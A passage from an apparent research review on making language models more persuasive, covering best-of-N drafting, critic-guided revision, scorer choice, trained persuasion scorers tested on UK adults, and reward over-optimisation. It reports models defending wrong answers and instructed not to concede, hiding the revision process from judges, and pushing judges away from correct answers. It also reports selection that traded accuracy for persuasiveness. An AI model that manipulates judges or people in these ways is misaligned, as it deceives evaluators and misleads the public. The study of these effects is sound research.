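Against the same best-of-4 opponent, Claude 2.1 won 41.3% with two criticisms (c2) and 43.0% with sixteen (c16), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If useful criticisms were rare but easy to recognise, sixteen should have helped much more than two. The sixteen criticisms may all have made much the same points. Some may have been much better than others, and the rater unable to tell which because it couldn't see the story. Or the criticism may have been sound and the debater failed to act on it.

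Comparing c16 with best-of-N is also a poor test of the explanation, because best-of-N ends with a choice based on the predicted verdict and c16 doesn't. The bo4 c8 debater does end with such a choice, and it won 54.4% against GPT-4-Turbo c16, compared with 56.6% for plain best-of-4. So eight criticisms and a second set of four candidates added nothing measurable to best-of-4. This supports the researchers' view that the criticism was not very useful, at least to GPT-4-Turbo. Keeping the original draft among the final candidates would show how often revision makes an argument worse. Giving the same debaters criticism from skilled human readers would show whether the main problem is the quality of the criticism or the debaters' ability to use it.

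Research on self-correction is another reason to expect little from retries. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues to argue that self-correction depends heavily on an objective check, such as running the code, which persuasion lacks. The 2023 and 2024 papers predate models trained to check and revise their reasoning before answering, so current models may do better. They also deal more with correcting mistakes than with improving weak rhetoric, which requires knowing what will convince a judge.

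Khan and colleagues' debates do have one objective check, the program that marks quotations. This check may explain why Claude 2.1 gained more than GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1 invented quotations more often, so the critic had more definite errors to point out. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were genuine, which left the critic to offer opinions about strategy. The match results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment never varied whether the critic could see the marks.

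### Criticism made the wrong side give up

Persuaders defending a wrong answer conceded more often after criticism. In the debate about Teena, a critic helping B's defender could correctly object that the conversation about isotopes happens at dinner, after the hike. No revision can fix that, because the story doesn't support answer B. A model trained to be honest may then admit that its answer is wrong, even when instructed to defend it.

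Conceding hurts the experiment as well as the persuader, because it reveals the correct answer and so raises judge accuracy without the judge having weighed any arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts for Elo rating (and for win rate in consultancy), since a persuader that gives up on wrong answers loses contests. In consultancy, minor changes to the wording of prompts sometimes led to concessions on a further 2–3% of all questions.

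Four changes to the prompts made concessions less frequent:

- The request for a revision repeated the answer that the persuader had to defend.
- It told the persuader explicitly not to concede.
- It allowed the persuader to ignore any part of the criticism that would compromise its argument.
- The critic's own prompt asked for constructive advice that would help the persuader keep defending its side. If the story contained no supporting quotation, the critic was to suggest a strategy that didn't need one.

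After the last change, the critic only has to suggest how to continue the case and no longer has to assess whether it is sound.

Some persuaders also revealed the revision process by mentioning "the critique" in arguments meant for the judge, and those arguing for the wrong side did so more often. The researchers told them not to and rejected any revision containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument, so the judge received the original.

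### Revising for an imagined audience

Newer debate systems revise their arguments privately using feedback from simulated readers or listeners. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeDebater, a system for timed debates with opening, rebuttal and closing speeches. After TreeDebater drafts a speech, a simulated audience comments on its clarity, evidence, engagement and persuasiveness. The system retrieves outlines of similar human debates to ground these comments. It then revises the speech and adjusts its length to fit the time limit, using a text-to-speech model to estimate the speaking time.

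It also prepares for the opponent. Before the debate, it builds a tree of possible replies to each of its claims, replies to those replies, and so on. It rates an argument by subtracting the strength of the best counter-argument from the argument's own score:

```
strength = own score − γ × strength of the best counter-argument
```

The factor γ discounts replies, because an opponent may choose not to make them. With γ at 0.5, an argument that scores 0.8 but has a counter-argument of strength 0.6 falls to 0.5, while one that scores 0.7 and has a counter-argument of strength 0.2 falls to 0.6 and becomes the better choice. Khan and colleagues' scorer couldn't make this comparison, because it received only a stock reply in place of the opponent's real one.

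Wang and colleagues had people compare TreeDebater with an earlier system, Agent4Debate, both running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. People preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate in comparisons of single speeches and 3.5 times as often in whole debates. Without ties, those ratios would mean win rates of 60% and 78%. The results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the simulated audience contributed. Agent4Debate also includes a reviewer model, so both systems have built-in review and the comparison doesn't test revision against no revision.

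### Starting again with a lesson from the last attempt

A persuader that can learn from a failed attempt should need fewer attempts than one that tries at random. Cai (2026) compared the two in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, using fifty factual questions, such as what an actress's mother tongue is. The persuader had up to eight attempts to make a target model state a particular false answer, and the target had no memory of earlier attempts. DeepSeek-Chat served as the persuader, the target and the judge.

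The simplest persuader, which chose among strategies at random and had no memory, succeeded on 48 of the 50 questions. The most elaborate one succeeded on 45. It diagnosed each failure, then kept its strategy and refined the wording if the target had hesitated or asked for evidence, or switched to a different strategy if the target had firmly corrected it. Three other versions succeeded on 45, 46 and 47.

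These figures don't show that memory is useless or harmful. With fifty questions, a gap of three questions between equally good methods would arise by chance more than four times in ten. The test also left almost no room for memory to improve the result. If all questions were equally hard, a persuader that succeeded in a third of its independent attempts would reach 96% within eight. If memory raised its success rate from a third to a half from the third attempt onwards, which would be a large improvement, the total would rise only to about 99%, or fewer than two extra questions. Counting the attempts needed for the first success, or limiting the persuader to two or three attempts, would test memory much better.

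Cai also had a model sort the successes into genuine persuasion, where the target stated the false answer as fact, and compliance, where the target gave the answer only because the prompt asked for it or set up a hypothetical. The model classed 84.7% of the random persuader's successes as genuine, and 78.6% of the most elaborate persuader's. Cai infers that refined arguments make the target more wary. The sorting was not independent, since DeepSeek-Chat was both the sorter and the target. The distinction matters for any retry method because a persuader that revises until a program finds the desired answer may only have found a better way to instruct the target to give it.

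### Pressing on in the same conversation

Cai wiped the target's memory on the theory that a model that has refused once will keep refusing in order to stay consistent. The experiment doesn't test this theory, because it has no condition in which the target keeps its memory. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared a continuing conversation with a fresh judgement, and most of the models they tested were persuaded more easily in the conversation.

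One study collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, a model answered a question and then received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up from the user. In the other, the same model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. Averaged over eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, models accepted the rebuttal 56.1% of the time as a follow-up and 43.6% side by side. The difference varied greatly between models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the rebuttal 86.0% of the time as a follow-up and 56.5% side by side, while for DeepSeek V3 the gap was about five points and not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini accepted the rebuttal less often as a follow-up (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

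The conversation helped wrong rebuttals slightly more than right ones. On average, the model gave up a correct first answer about 31% of the time side by side and 45% of the time in the conversation. For a wrong first answer, the rate rose from about 56% to 66%. A persuader assigned to a wrong answer would therefore benefit from being able to reply to the judge.

The persuader would not need a good reply. Stating what the answer "should be", with no reasons, won 84.5% of the time, far more often than giving the full reasoning. A formal request to assess the same answer, also without reasons, won only 24.1% of the time. So a persuader that succeeds on its second try in a conversation may have learned nothing about the judge. A fair test of learning would compare follow-ups that respond to the judge's objections with follow-ups that only insist on the answer.

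These results don't refute Cai's theory, which is about models that have already rejected an attempt to persuade them. Kim and Khashabi's models had only answered a question before the rebuttal arrived. But the results suggest an explanation for the concessions in Khan and colleagues' debates, where criticism also reached the persuader as a follow-up message about something it had just written. A persuader that abandons its side after criticism may be showing the same tendency to give way.

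Ayromlou and colleagues studied much longer conversations. One model defended an opinion taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the persuader had up to twenty rounds to make it concede. After every round, the defender rated how convinced it was from 1 to 10, so the persuader could see which arguments were working.

Their method also gives the persuader a new strategy in each round. One module keeps a list of claims the defender has committed to and looks for a flaw in the defender's latest argument. The system then searches a prepared collection of abstract plans, based on people's successful arguments, for one that exploits a similar kind of flaw. The persuader applies that plan to the current topic. In one debate, the defender said that swear words were harmless but admitted that it stopped its own children from swearing to avoid trouble at school. A persuader without the method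 overlooked this contradiction, argued about stress hormones and failed to win. The persuader with the method raised the contradiction in round 3 and won in round 9.

Across a test set of 200 topics, the method raised Gemini Flash 3.0's win rate from 69.5% to 84.0%. Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 rose from 72.0% to 81.5%, but it reached the same rate with a simpler catalogue of general advice. It is less clear whether the gains came from giving fresh advice in every round. Flash 3.0 won 83.7% when it received a fixed plan based on the original human debate about the same topic. Flash Lite won 75.5% with the fixed plan, six points below the new method, but with 200 topics the standard error of such a difference is about four points. Every version of the persuader also saw the defender's score, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that feedback. Training may teach a similar skill. In *Implicit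 Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained on whole conversations learned to diagnose its target before acting.

The defender's instructions mattered about as much as the persuader's method. Ayromlou and colleagues had told the defender to think of at least two flaws in the persuader's argument before considering a concession, and to concede only when it had no counter-arguments left. When they removed these rules, the win rate of Flash 3.0 without any added strategy rose from 69.5% to 85.5%, slightly above the win rate with retrieved strategies against the stricter defender.

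## Which model picks the winning reply

Generating sixteen drafts or sixteen criticisms helps only if the scorer can identify which will work on the judge. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both ranked the drafts and gave the main verdicts, so the scorer and the judge were about as closely matched as possible. When the judge is a person, or a model the persuader can't query in advance, something else has to score the drafts.

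### What each scorer has to know

When the persuader can query the judge's own model, that model is the obvious choice for scoring drafts. It must be given the same question as the judge, and the persuader must be able to measure its confidence. This has become harder since 2023. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta point out that many providers of leading models no longer expose token probabilities, and that reasoning models reason before they answer. The persuader can instead run the judge several times on each draft and count the votes, but this is a much coarser measure. With eight votes per draft, the standard error of the estimated probability can reach 18 percentage points. The two drafts about Gorb, which GPT-4-Turbo rated at 99.98% and 95.4%, would usually tie.

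The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. The Meta researchers had nine models judge the same material, either by choosing between two verdicts or by grading it from 1 to 5, and then argued against the result. On one set of safety cases, a scripted counterargument changed 20.7% of the two-way verdicts but only 2.2% of the grades. Part of that gap exists because a grade had to move at least two points to count as changed. Still, a scorer that has to choose between A and B may rank drafts poorly for a judge that grades from 1 to 5.

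If the judge is unavailable, another model can stand in for it, given the judge's instructions and whatever the judge will see. GPT-4-Turbo did this in Khan and colleagues' final trial with human judges, and Wang and colleagues' simulated audience is a similar idea. The stand-in also has to respond to arguments as the judge does, and no prompt can guarantee that. In one *Jagged Judges* task, models decided whether answers to political questions were evasive. Averaged over six kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its binary verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. A model that changes its verdict so easily would probably rate nearly every draft a success, so it would be little help in choosing one for a judge that rarely changes its verdict.

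The model that picks the winning reply can simply be told to choose the most persuasive text, so it doesn't need to know anything about the judge. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating system that works this way. Several components write candidate sentences, and another chooses the most persuasive set. They compared this system with the plain models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) and with a version that could also look up examples of arguments. Thirteen students debated as well.

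The ranking depended on the judging method. Crowd workers who compared excerpts ranked all nine model variants above all thirteen students. A formal procedure, under which a debater loses by conceding or retracting its opening claim, placed the models much lower and left the students competitive. The gap between the two rankings was wider for the versions with the extra components. An instruction to be persuasive may therefore favour text that impresses readers over text that withstands an opponent's challenges, although these versions also differed from the plain models in several other ways. The crowd workers agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.188 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so their ranking doesn't describe what any particular judge finds most persuasive.

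Training a scorer to predict changes in people's beliefs takes a large number of past conversations, each with a measurement of the listener's opinion before and after, but no theory of what persuades people.

### Model judges that did no scoring

GPT-3.5-Turbo won 77.4% of the time when it had sixteen drafts to its opponent's one. Its win rate fell to 72.8% when Claude 2.1 was the judge and to 64.3% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Neither of these judges had scored the drafts.

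Five more matches from the tournament follow the same order. In each, a debater that chose among four or eight drafts faced a copy of the same model that had revised a single draft after criticism. The debaters with several drafts won an average of 58.2% of contests when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 56.8% when Claude 2.1 judged, and only 51.2% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

If gains carried over mainly because two models had similar training, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have shown a larger gain than Claude 2.1, since it comes from the same developer as the scorer and Claude 2.1 comes from a competitor. Instead, Claude 2.1 showed the larger gain. The judge's ability seems to matter more, since weaker judges separated good persuaders from bad ones less sharply. But with only two held-out judges, the effect of ability is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

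Ability may not explain the whole loss either, because the tournament's results for criticism suggested that part of best-of-N's lead is specific to the model that did the scoring.

### Changing the scorer instead of the judge

Khan and colleagues also kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but replaced the scorer with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. They repeated the tournament's best-of-N and criticism strategies in debates between two copies of the same persuader. The judge was less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo was also the scorer, and its accuracy rose less clearly as N increased. The researchers think the two models rate arguments differently, so GPT-4-Base often doesn't pick the draft most likely to convince GPT-4-Turbo.

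This experiment gives only indirect evidence about persuasion. When copies of a persuader debate each other, both use the same scorer, so the win rate can't show which scorer is better. The researchers plotted the new accuracy figures against the persuaders' ratings from the original tournament, and acknowledge that those ratings might have changed with the scorer. A direct test would match two copies of one persuader against each other, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing the drafts for one side and GPT-4-Base for the other.

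GPT-4-Base is also an extreme choice of substitute. In a related test of the judges' confidence, it was so biased towards one position that it always predicted answer A. This bias need not distort a ranking, because all the drafts in a batch defend the same answer in the same position. But a model whose predictions depend so heavily on position may respond only weakly to the arguments. The results with Claude 2.1 suggest that an instruction-trained model of similar ability might be a much better substitute.

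### Ratings from models and verdicts from people

Khan and colleagues' trials with human judges ran for about two months and used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, then GPT-4-Base and finally GPT-4-Turbo as the scorer. The judges' accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. The prompts, word limits and questions also changed from trial to trial, so this range can't isolate the scorer's effect. At most, it suggests that the choice of scorer made no dramatic difference to how often people found the right answer.

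One of the later trials tested whether ratings from model judges predict how persuaders do with people. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 with four drafts at 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen drafts at −60, a 139-point gap that predicts Claude would win 69% of contests between them. Yet across 519 human judgements, the two persuaders produced very similar results. Both did worse than GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts, although its rating of 141 was only 62 points above Claude's.

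The researchers conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. That is plausible, but the trial never had the two persuaders debate each other. It measured how accurate people were when each persuader debated a copy of itself, and how far each could sway them as a consultant. Two persuaders of different strength can produce the same accuracy when each debates a copy of itself. In the consultancies, the persuader's own model also generated the questions on the judge's behalf, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was questioned by a weaker model than Claude 2.1 was. This may have hidden part of the difference between them.

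None of these trials compared how well the same model persuades people with and without selection on the same questions. They show that people are persuaded somewhat differently from models, but not how much of the gain from best-of-N carries over to people.

### A scorer trained on changes of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test on people. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to persuade them of a position. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The measured effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

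The researchers built the scorer by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the outcome would be. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment, or 20 in the third, and sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The researchers call this reward modelling and class it with post-training, but it is best-of-N sampling with a trained scorer and leaves the persuader's weights unchanged.

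The researchers compared the scorer with fine-tuning the persuader to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested two Llama models with neither method, the scorer alone, fine-tuning alone, and both. They couldn't fine-tune many of the commercial models, so those used only the scorer.

| Persuaders | Method | Change in effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Trained scorer | +2.32 |
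| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4.5 | Trained scorer, second experiment | −0.08 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 and March 2025), GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | Trained scorer, third experiment | +0.80 |

The preprint and the version accepted by *Science* give the same results, and the accepted version adds the baselines. The Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points without either method, so the scorer made them about a third more persuasive. The commercial models had a baseline of 9.8 points and gained an average of 0.63 points over the two experiments, or about 6%.

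The researchers found no significant interaction between the two methods, so together they gave the Llama models roughly the sum of their separate gains. That would be about 2.6 points, nearly all from the scorer. Imitating successful conversations may have failed because many of them succeeded for reasons largely unrelated to the model's replies, such as a listener who was already wavering. The scorer was trained on far more conversations and compares replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation.

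The smaller Llama model gained the most. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two Llama models gained 2.32 points on average, so the larger one probably gained about a point and a half. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo similarly gained much more from extra drafts than GPT-4-Turbo did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. This is also the explanation given for the tournament result.

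A mismatch between scorer and persuader is a less likely cause. The scorer was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, so it should have worked best on GPT-4o's replies, but it helped the Llama models more. Increasing the candidates from 12 to 20 can't explain the better result in the third experiment. If reply quality is normally distributed, the increase raises the best reply's expected advantage over the average by only about 15%. The gap between the second and third experiments may be chance, since the published p-values imply that it is less than two standard errors.

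The experiments probably understate what selection can do. The researchers randomly gave each persuader one of eight instructions, such as to supply facts or to tell stories, and all of its candidate replies followed that instruction. The scorer would have had more varied replies to choose from if some had told stories and others had cited statistics. But choosing the right instruction in advance had an effect comparable to that of selection and didn't require a scorer. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion 2.29 points further than just telling it to be persuasive.

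### Does the scorer need to know the individual?

A scorer for human listeners can predict what persuades the average listener, or it can adjust its prediction to the individual. In a random half of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second approach by giving their scorer the listener's initial opinion and reasons, along with details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They also tried adding personal information to the persuader's prompt and fine-tuning the persuader on it.

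Across all these methods, personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. People in this population seem to find largely the same messages persuasive, at least when the persuader writes to strangers about politics. A scorer can therefore identify most of what makes a reply persuasive without any information about the individual.

The scorer may still need training data from the population it will be used to persuade. It was trained on responses from people recruited on the same online platform, in the same country and on largely the same issues as the people it was later used to persuade. Some were the same people, because the 76,977 participants in the three experiments were only 42,357 different individuals. The gain extended to new conversations and to persuaders that were not in the scorer's training data, but it has not been tested in another country,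 or with a jury or an expert reviewer.

### The cost in accuracy

When the scorer chose the Llama models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised the share by 4.89 points but did not make the models measurably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract factual claims from the conversations and a version with web search to check them. The ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

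A likely cause is that the scorer learned only from changes in opinion, so a false claim would not lower a reply's score unless listeners noticed it. Newer evidence suggests they rarely do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up.

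The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not the reason for it. When researchers in the 2025 experiments told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A scorer that rejected false claims might therefore make the persuader only slightly less persuasive, although nobody in these experiments tried one.

The Llama models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation when the scorer chose their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the number of claims a major factor in persuasion, and estimate from their comparison of instructions that each extra claim adds about 0.30 points. At that rate, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Either the scorer was mostly selecting for something else, such as claims that answered the listener's objection, or the estimate is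 too low for this kind of change.

Developers' own training had larger effects on both persuasiveness and accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. A persuader's operator would have gained more persuasiveness by switching to the newer model than by using the scorer to choose among twenty replies from the old one.

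### What the 2026 study adds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people experienced in persuasion. The models followed the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply facts. They moved opinion by 13.9 points on average in the first two of the four experiments, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The study didn't compare the same model with and without selection, so the effect of a trained scorer on the models of 2026 is unknown. If that effect continues to shrink as models improve, it may be very small.

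One of its experiments suggests that selection could still help when messages are short. The researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human writer. The AI then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Under such a limit, a persuader can't win by the number of claims it makes, so its choice of claims should matter more. Khan and colleagues' debaters had a similar limit of 150 words per argument.

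The gains from selection may also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the extra effect from a trained scorer shrank by the same proportion, about 0.3 of the Llama models' 2.32 points would remain, and about 0.1 of the commercial models' 0.63. No follow-up has directly measured how much of the extra effect remains.

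### One model in all three roles

In part of Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo was the persuader, the scorer and the judge. Zheng and colleagues (2023) had found that model judges tend to favour their own text. Changing the judge altered the ranking of some debaters, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on their own model.

A model might also be easier to persuade with arguments from its own family, even if it doesn't favour its own writing in general. *Jagged Judges* can be used to look for this in recent models, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Grok-4.1 Reasoning each tried to change the verdicts of all nine judges, including their own, adapting their arguments over ten turns. Averaged over the nine judges, these persuaders changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the judging task. Where a correct answer was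 known, they moved verdicts away from it far more often than towards it.

If some models are easier for their own family to persuade, a persuader would earn a higher rating from a judge in its own family without being more persuasive to anyone else. That would make contests between different models harder to interpret. A contest between a reply chosen from sixteen drafts and a single draft by the same model would be less affected, because both sides would have the same advantage.

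Using the same model to write, score and judge replies could increase or reduce the gain from selection. A scorer identical to the judge predicts its verdict well, which should help. But if the model rates its own arguments highly, it may give all sixteen drafts high scores, leaving little basis for choosing between them. This is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo gaining the least from extra drafts in the tournament, though the similarity of its drafts could also be the cause. The model may also miss the same flaw when writing, scoring and judging, in which case the flawed argument would win until it reached a different judge.

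An experiment could separate these possibilities by having two models serve as persuader, scorer and judge in all eight combinations. If persuaders have an advantage with judges from their own family, they would win more often whenever the persuader and judge were the same model, even with a single draft and no scorer. If the gain comes from matching the scorer to the judge, extra drafts would help more whenever the scorer and judge were the same model, regardless of which model wrote the drafts.

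## When a higher score stops meaning a better argument

If a persuader only has to win before one judge, and that judge's own model scores the drafts, then a draft that exploits the judge's errors is a good draft. Over-optimisation means that pursuing a higher score no longer improves what the score is meant to measure. It can occur only relative to another aim, such as convincing other judges or leading this one to the right answer. In the debate about Paul in Tangier, the misattributed quotation won, but it would not have convinced anyone who had read the story.

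A judge without a correct answer to compare against is especially prone to such errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that such a judge measures how plausible an answer looks, and that models trained against it find wrong answers that it accepts. The errors appeared with models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Using stronger judges, instructing judges to recompute the answer and combining several judges did not remove them. Khan and colleagues' judges were in a similar position, with only the marks on quotations as a partial check.

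### How much of a high score is quality

A simple model treats the score as a sum:

```
score = quality + error
```

Quality here means how convincing the argument would be to judges in general, and error is whatever is peculiar to this scorer. Suppose that the two are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average draft has a score of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the quality to expect behind a given score:

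```
expected quality = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))
```

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of sixteen drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it a score of about 2.5. On average, half of that score, about 1.25, is quality and the other half is error. The chosen draft is better than an average one, but only by about half the difference in their scores.

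Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in a randomised experiment, distinguishes this overestimate from regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. In the example, the score overstates the chosen draft's quality by 1.25, but the regret is only 0.52, because a perfect scorer would have picked a draft with a quality of 1.77.

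Some of the error is random and would change if the same model scored the draft again. Averaging four independent scorings cuts the variance of this random error to a quarter. If all the error in the example were random, averaging would raise the quality of the chosen draft from 1.25 to 1.58. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated scoring, a finer scale and separate scores for separate criteria all improve best-of-N selection, though its tasks are long runs by software agents and robots. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference, such as one for a confident tone, because it affects every scoring, and only a different judge can reveal it.

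The scale matters because a model's scores can be very close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines the scores that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to 180 attempts at command-line tasks, where every task had both successful and failed attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, all the scores lay between 0.346 and 0.625, and 139 of them were within 0.05 of 0.5. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so close scores do no harm in themselves, but a very small error can then change which draft ranks first.

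Revision scores are inflated in the same way. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes things worse by one point, measured with a random error whose standard deviation is also one point. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the change appears to gain about half a point while losing one. A persuader that kept its original argument unless the revision scored higher would reject most bad revisions of this kind, but it would accept some and record each of those as an improvement.

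In the normal model, if each judge's scores are measured in its own standard deviations, the share of the gain that carries over to a second judge equals the correlation between the two judges' scores. Two judges with independent errors as large as those in the example would have a correlation of 0.5, so half the gain would carry over. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), two of the paper's authors scored 100 open-ended answers blind. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the model judge's, slightly higher than the 0.73 between the two people. A second model judge, from another family, had a correlation of 0.60 with the first. The human scores were lower overall, which doesn't affect which answer ranks highest.

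These figures probably overstate how well the judge can select drafts. The answers that people scored covered the whole range of scores, whereas a scorer in best-of-N has to rank drafts that one model wrote for one prompt, most of which are similar in quality.

### When more drafts make the argument worse

With normal errors, the expected quality keeps rising with N, only more slowly than the score. For it to fall, the scorer has to be wrong in a particular way. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start by ranking all possible drafts by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the average true quality of the drafts at rank u, then

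```
expected quality of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du     (u from 0 to 1)
```

As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) shifts towards the top ranks. The chance that the chosen draft comes from the top 1% is 15% with sixteen drafts, 28% with thirty-two and 47% with sixty-four. A fault confined to the top 1% therefore affects few of the choices in best-of-16 but almost half of those in best-of-64. Gui and colleagues prove that more drafts can reduce quality only if Q decreases somewhere.

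Whether it does depends on the scorer's errors. If the quality of drafts has an upper limit, there are these possibilities:

| Scorer's errors | Expected quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, equally spread for good and bad drafts | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors more common than in a normal distribution) | Rises to a plateau below the best possible |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors not especially rare) | Returns to that of a random draft, after any initial rise |
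| Normal, but most spread out for bad drafts | Can end below that of a random draft |

A very high score can come from high quality, a large error or both. With normal errors, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so a draft that got part of its score from quality is much more likely to win than one that needed the larger error. With a typical heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an error of 4 is only about twice as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 99 is hardly more likely than one of 100, so a score that high no longer gives any information about quality.

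The last row of the table seems the most relevant to persuasion. Any competent scorer will probably give an accurate score to a draft built on a quotation that settles the question. The score of a draft without such evidence may vary much more, because it depends on whether the scorer detects the gap. With enough drafts, the highest score then goes to a weak argument that the scorer has overrated. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, this happened even with a scorer that ordered 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent it.

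Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same failure as a race. The drafts are a mixture of right and wrong answers, and best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the right ones beats the highest among the wrong ones. With few drafts, the average scores matter most. With many, the group whose scores vary more tends to supply the winner. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, and both follow normal distributions, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

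```
n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )
```

If the means are one point apart, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by half a point and about 3,000 when they differ by a quarter of a point. A small change in the scorer can therefore affect whether the problem ever appears. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had the higher average score, but with most of the scorers, the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

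In a debate, all sixteen drafts defend the same assigned answer, so the choice is between sound and unsound arguments for that answer. The same reasoning should still apply. Khan and colleagues found a wider gap between the best and worst scores among arguments for the wrong answer. This is consistent with that reasoning, but real differences in quality would produce the same pattern.

Higher-scoring replies seem to be worse only in uncommon cases. Gui and colleagues tested thirteen trained scorers on five kinds of task with up to 32 replies. The top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of scorer and task, all of which involved writing code. With one of those scorers, the share of correct programs was highest at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, including one of 340 billion parameters, choosing the top-scoring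 reply did harm at any N, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a random reply. All five tasks have answers that a program can check. Nobody has plotted quality against N for arguments, whose quality is much harder to measure.

### The 2022 curve

The best-known measurement of over-optimisation is by Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They wanted to know how far a scorer's ratings can rise before people stop preferring the higher-rated replies. Asking people about so many replies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a scorer with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and used most of these to train smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used a small scorer to choose among replies from a GPT-3 model, and scored the chosen replies with the gold model.

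The gold score first rose and then fell. Its gain over an unselected reply followed a simple curve:

```
KL = log n − (n − 1)/n
d  = √KL
gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)
```

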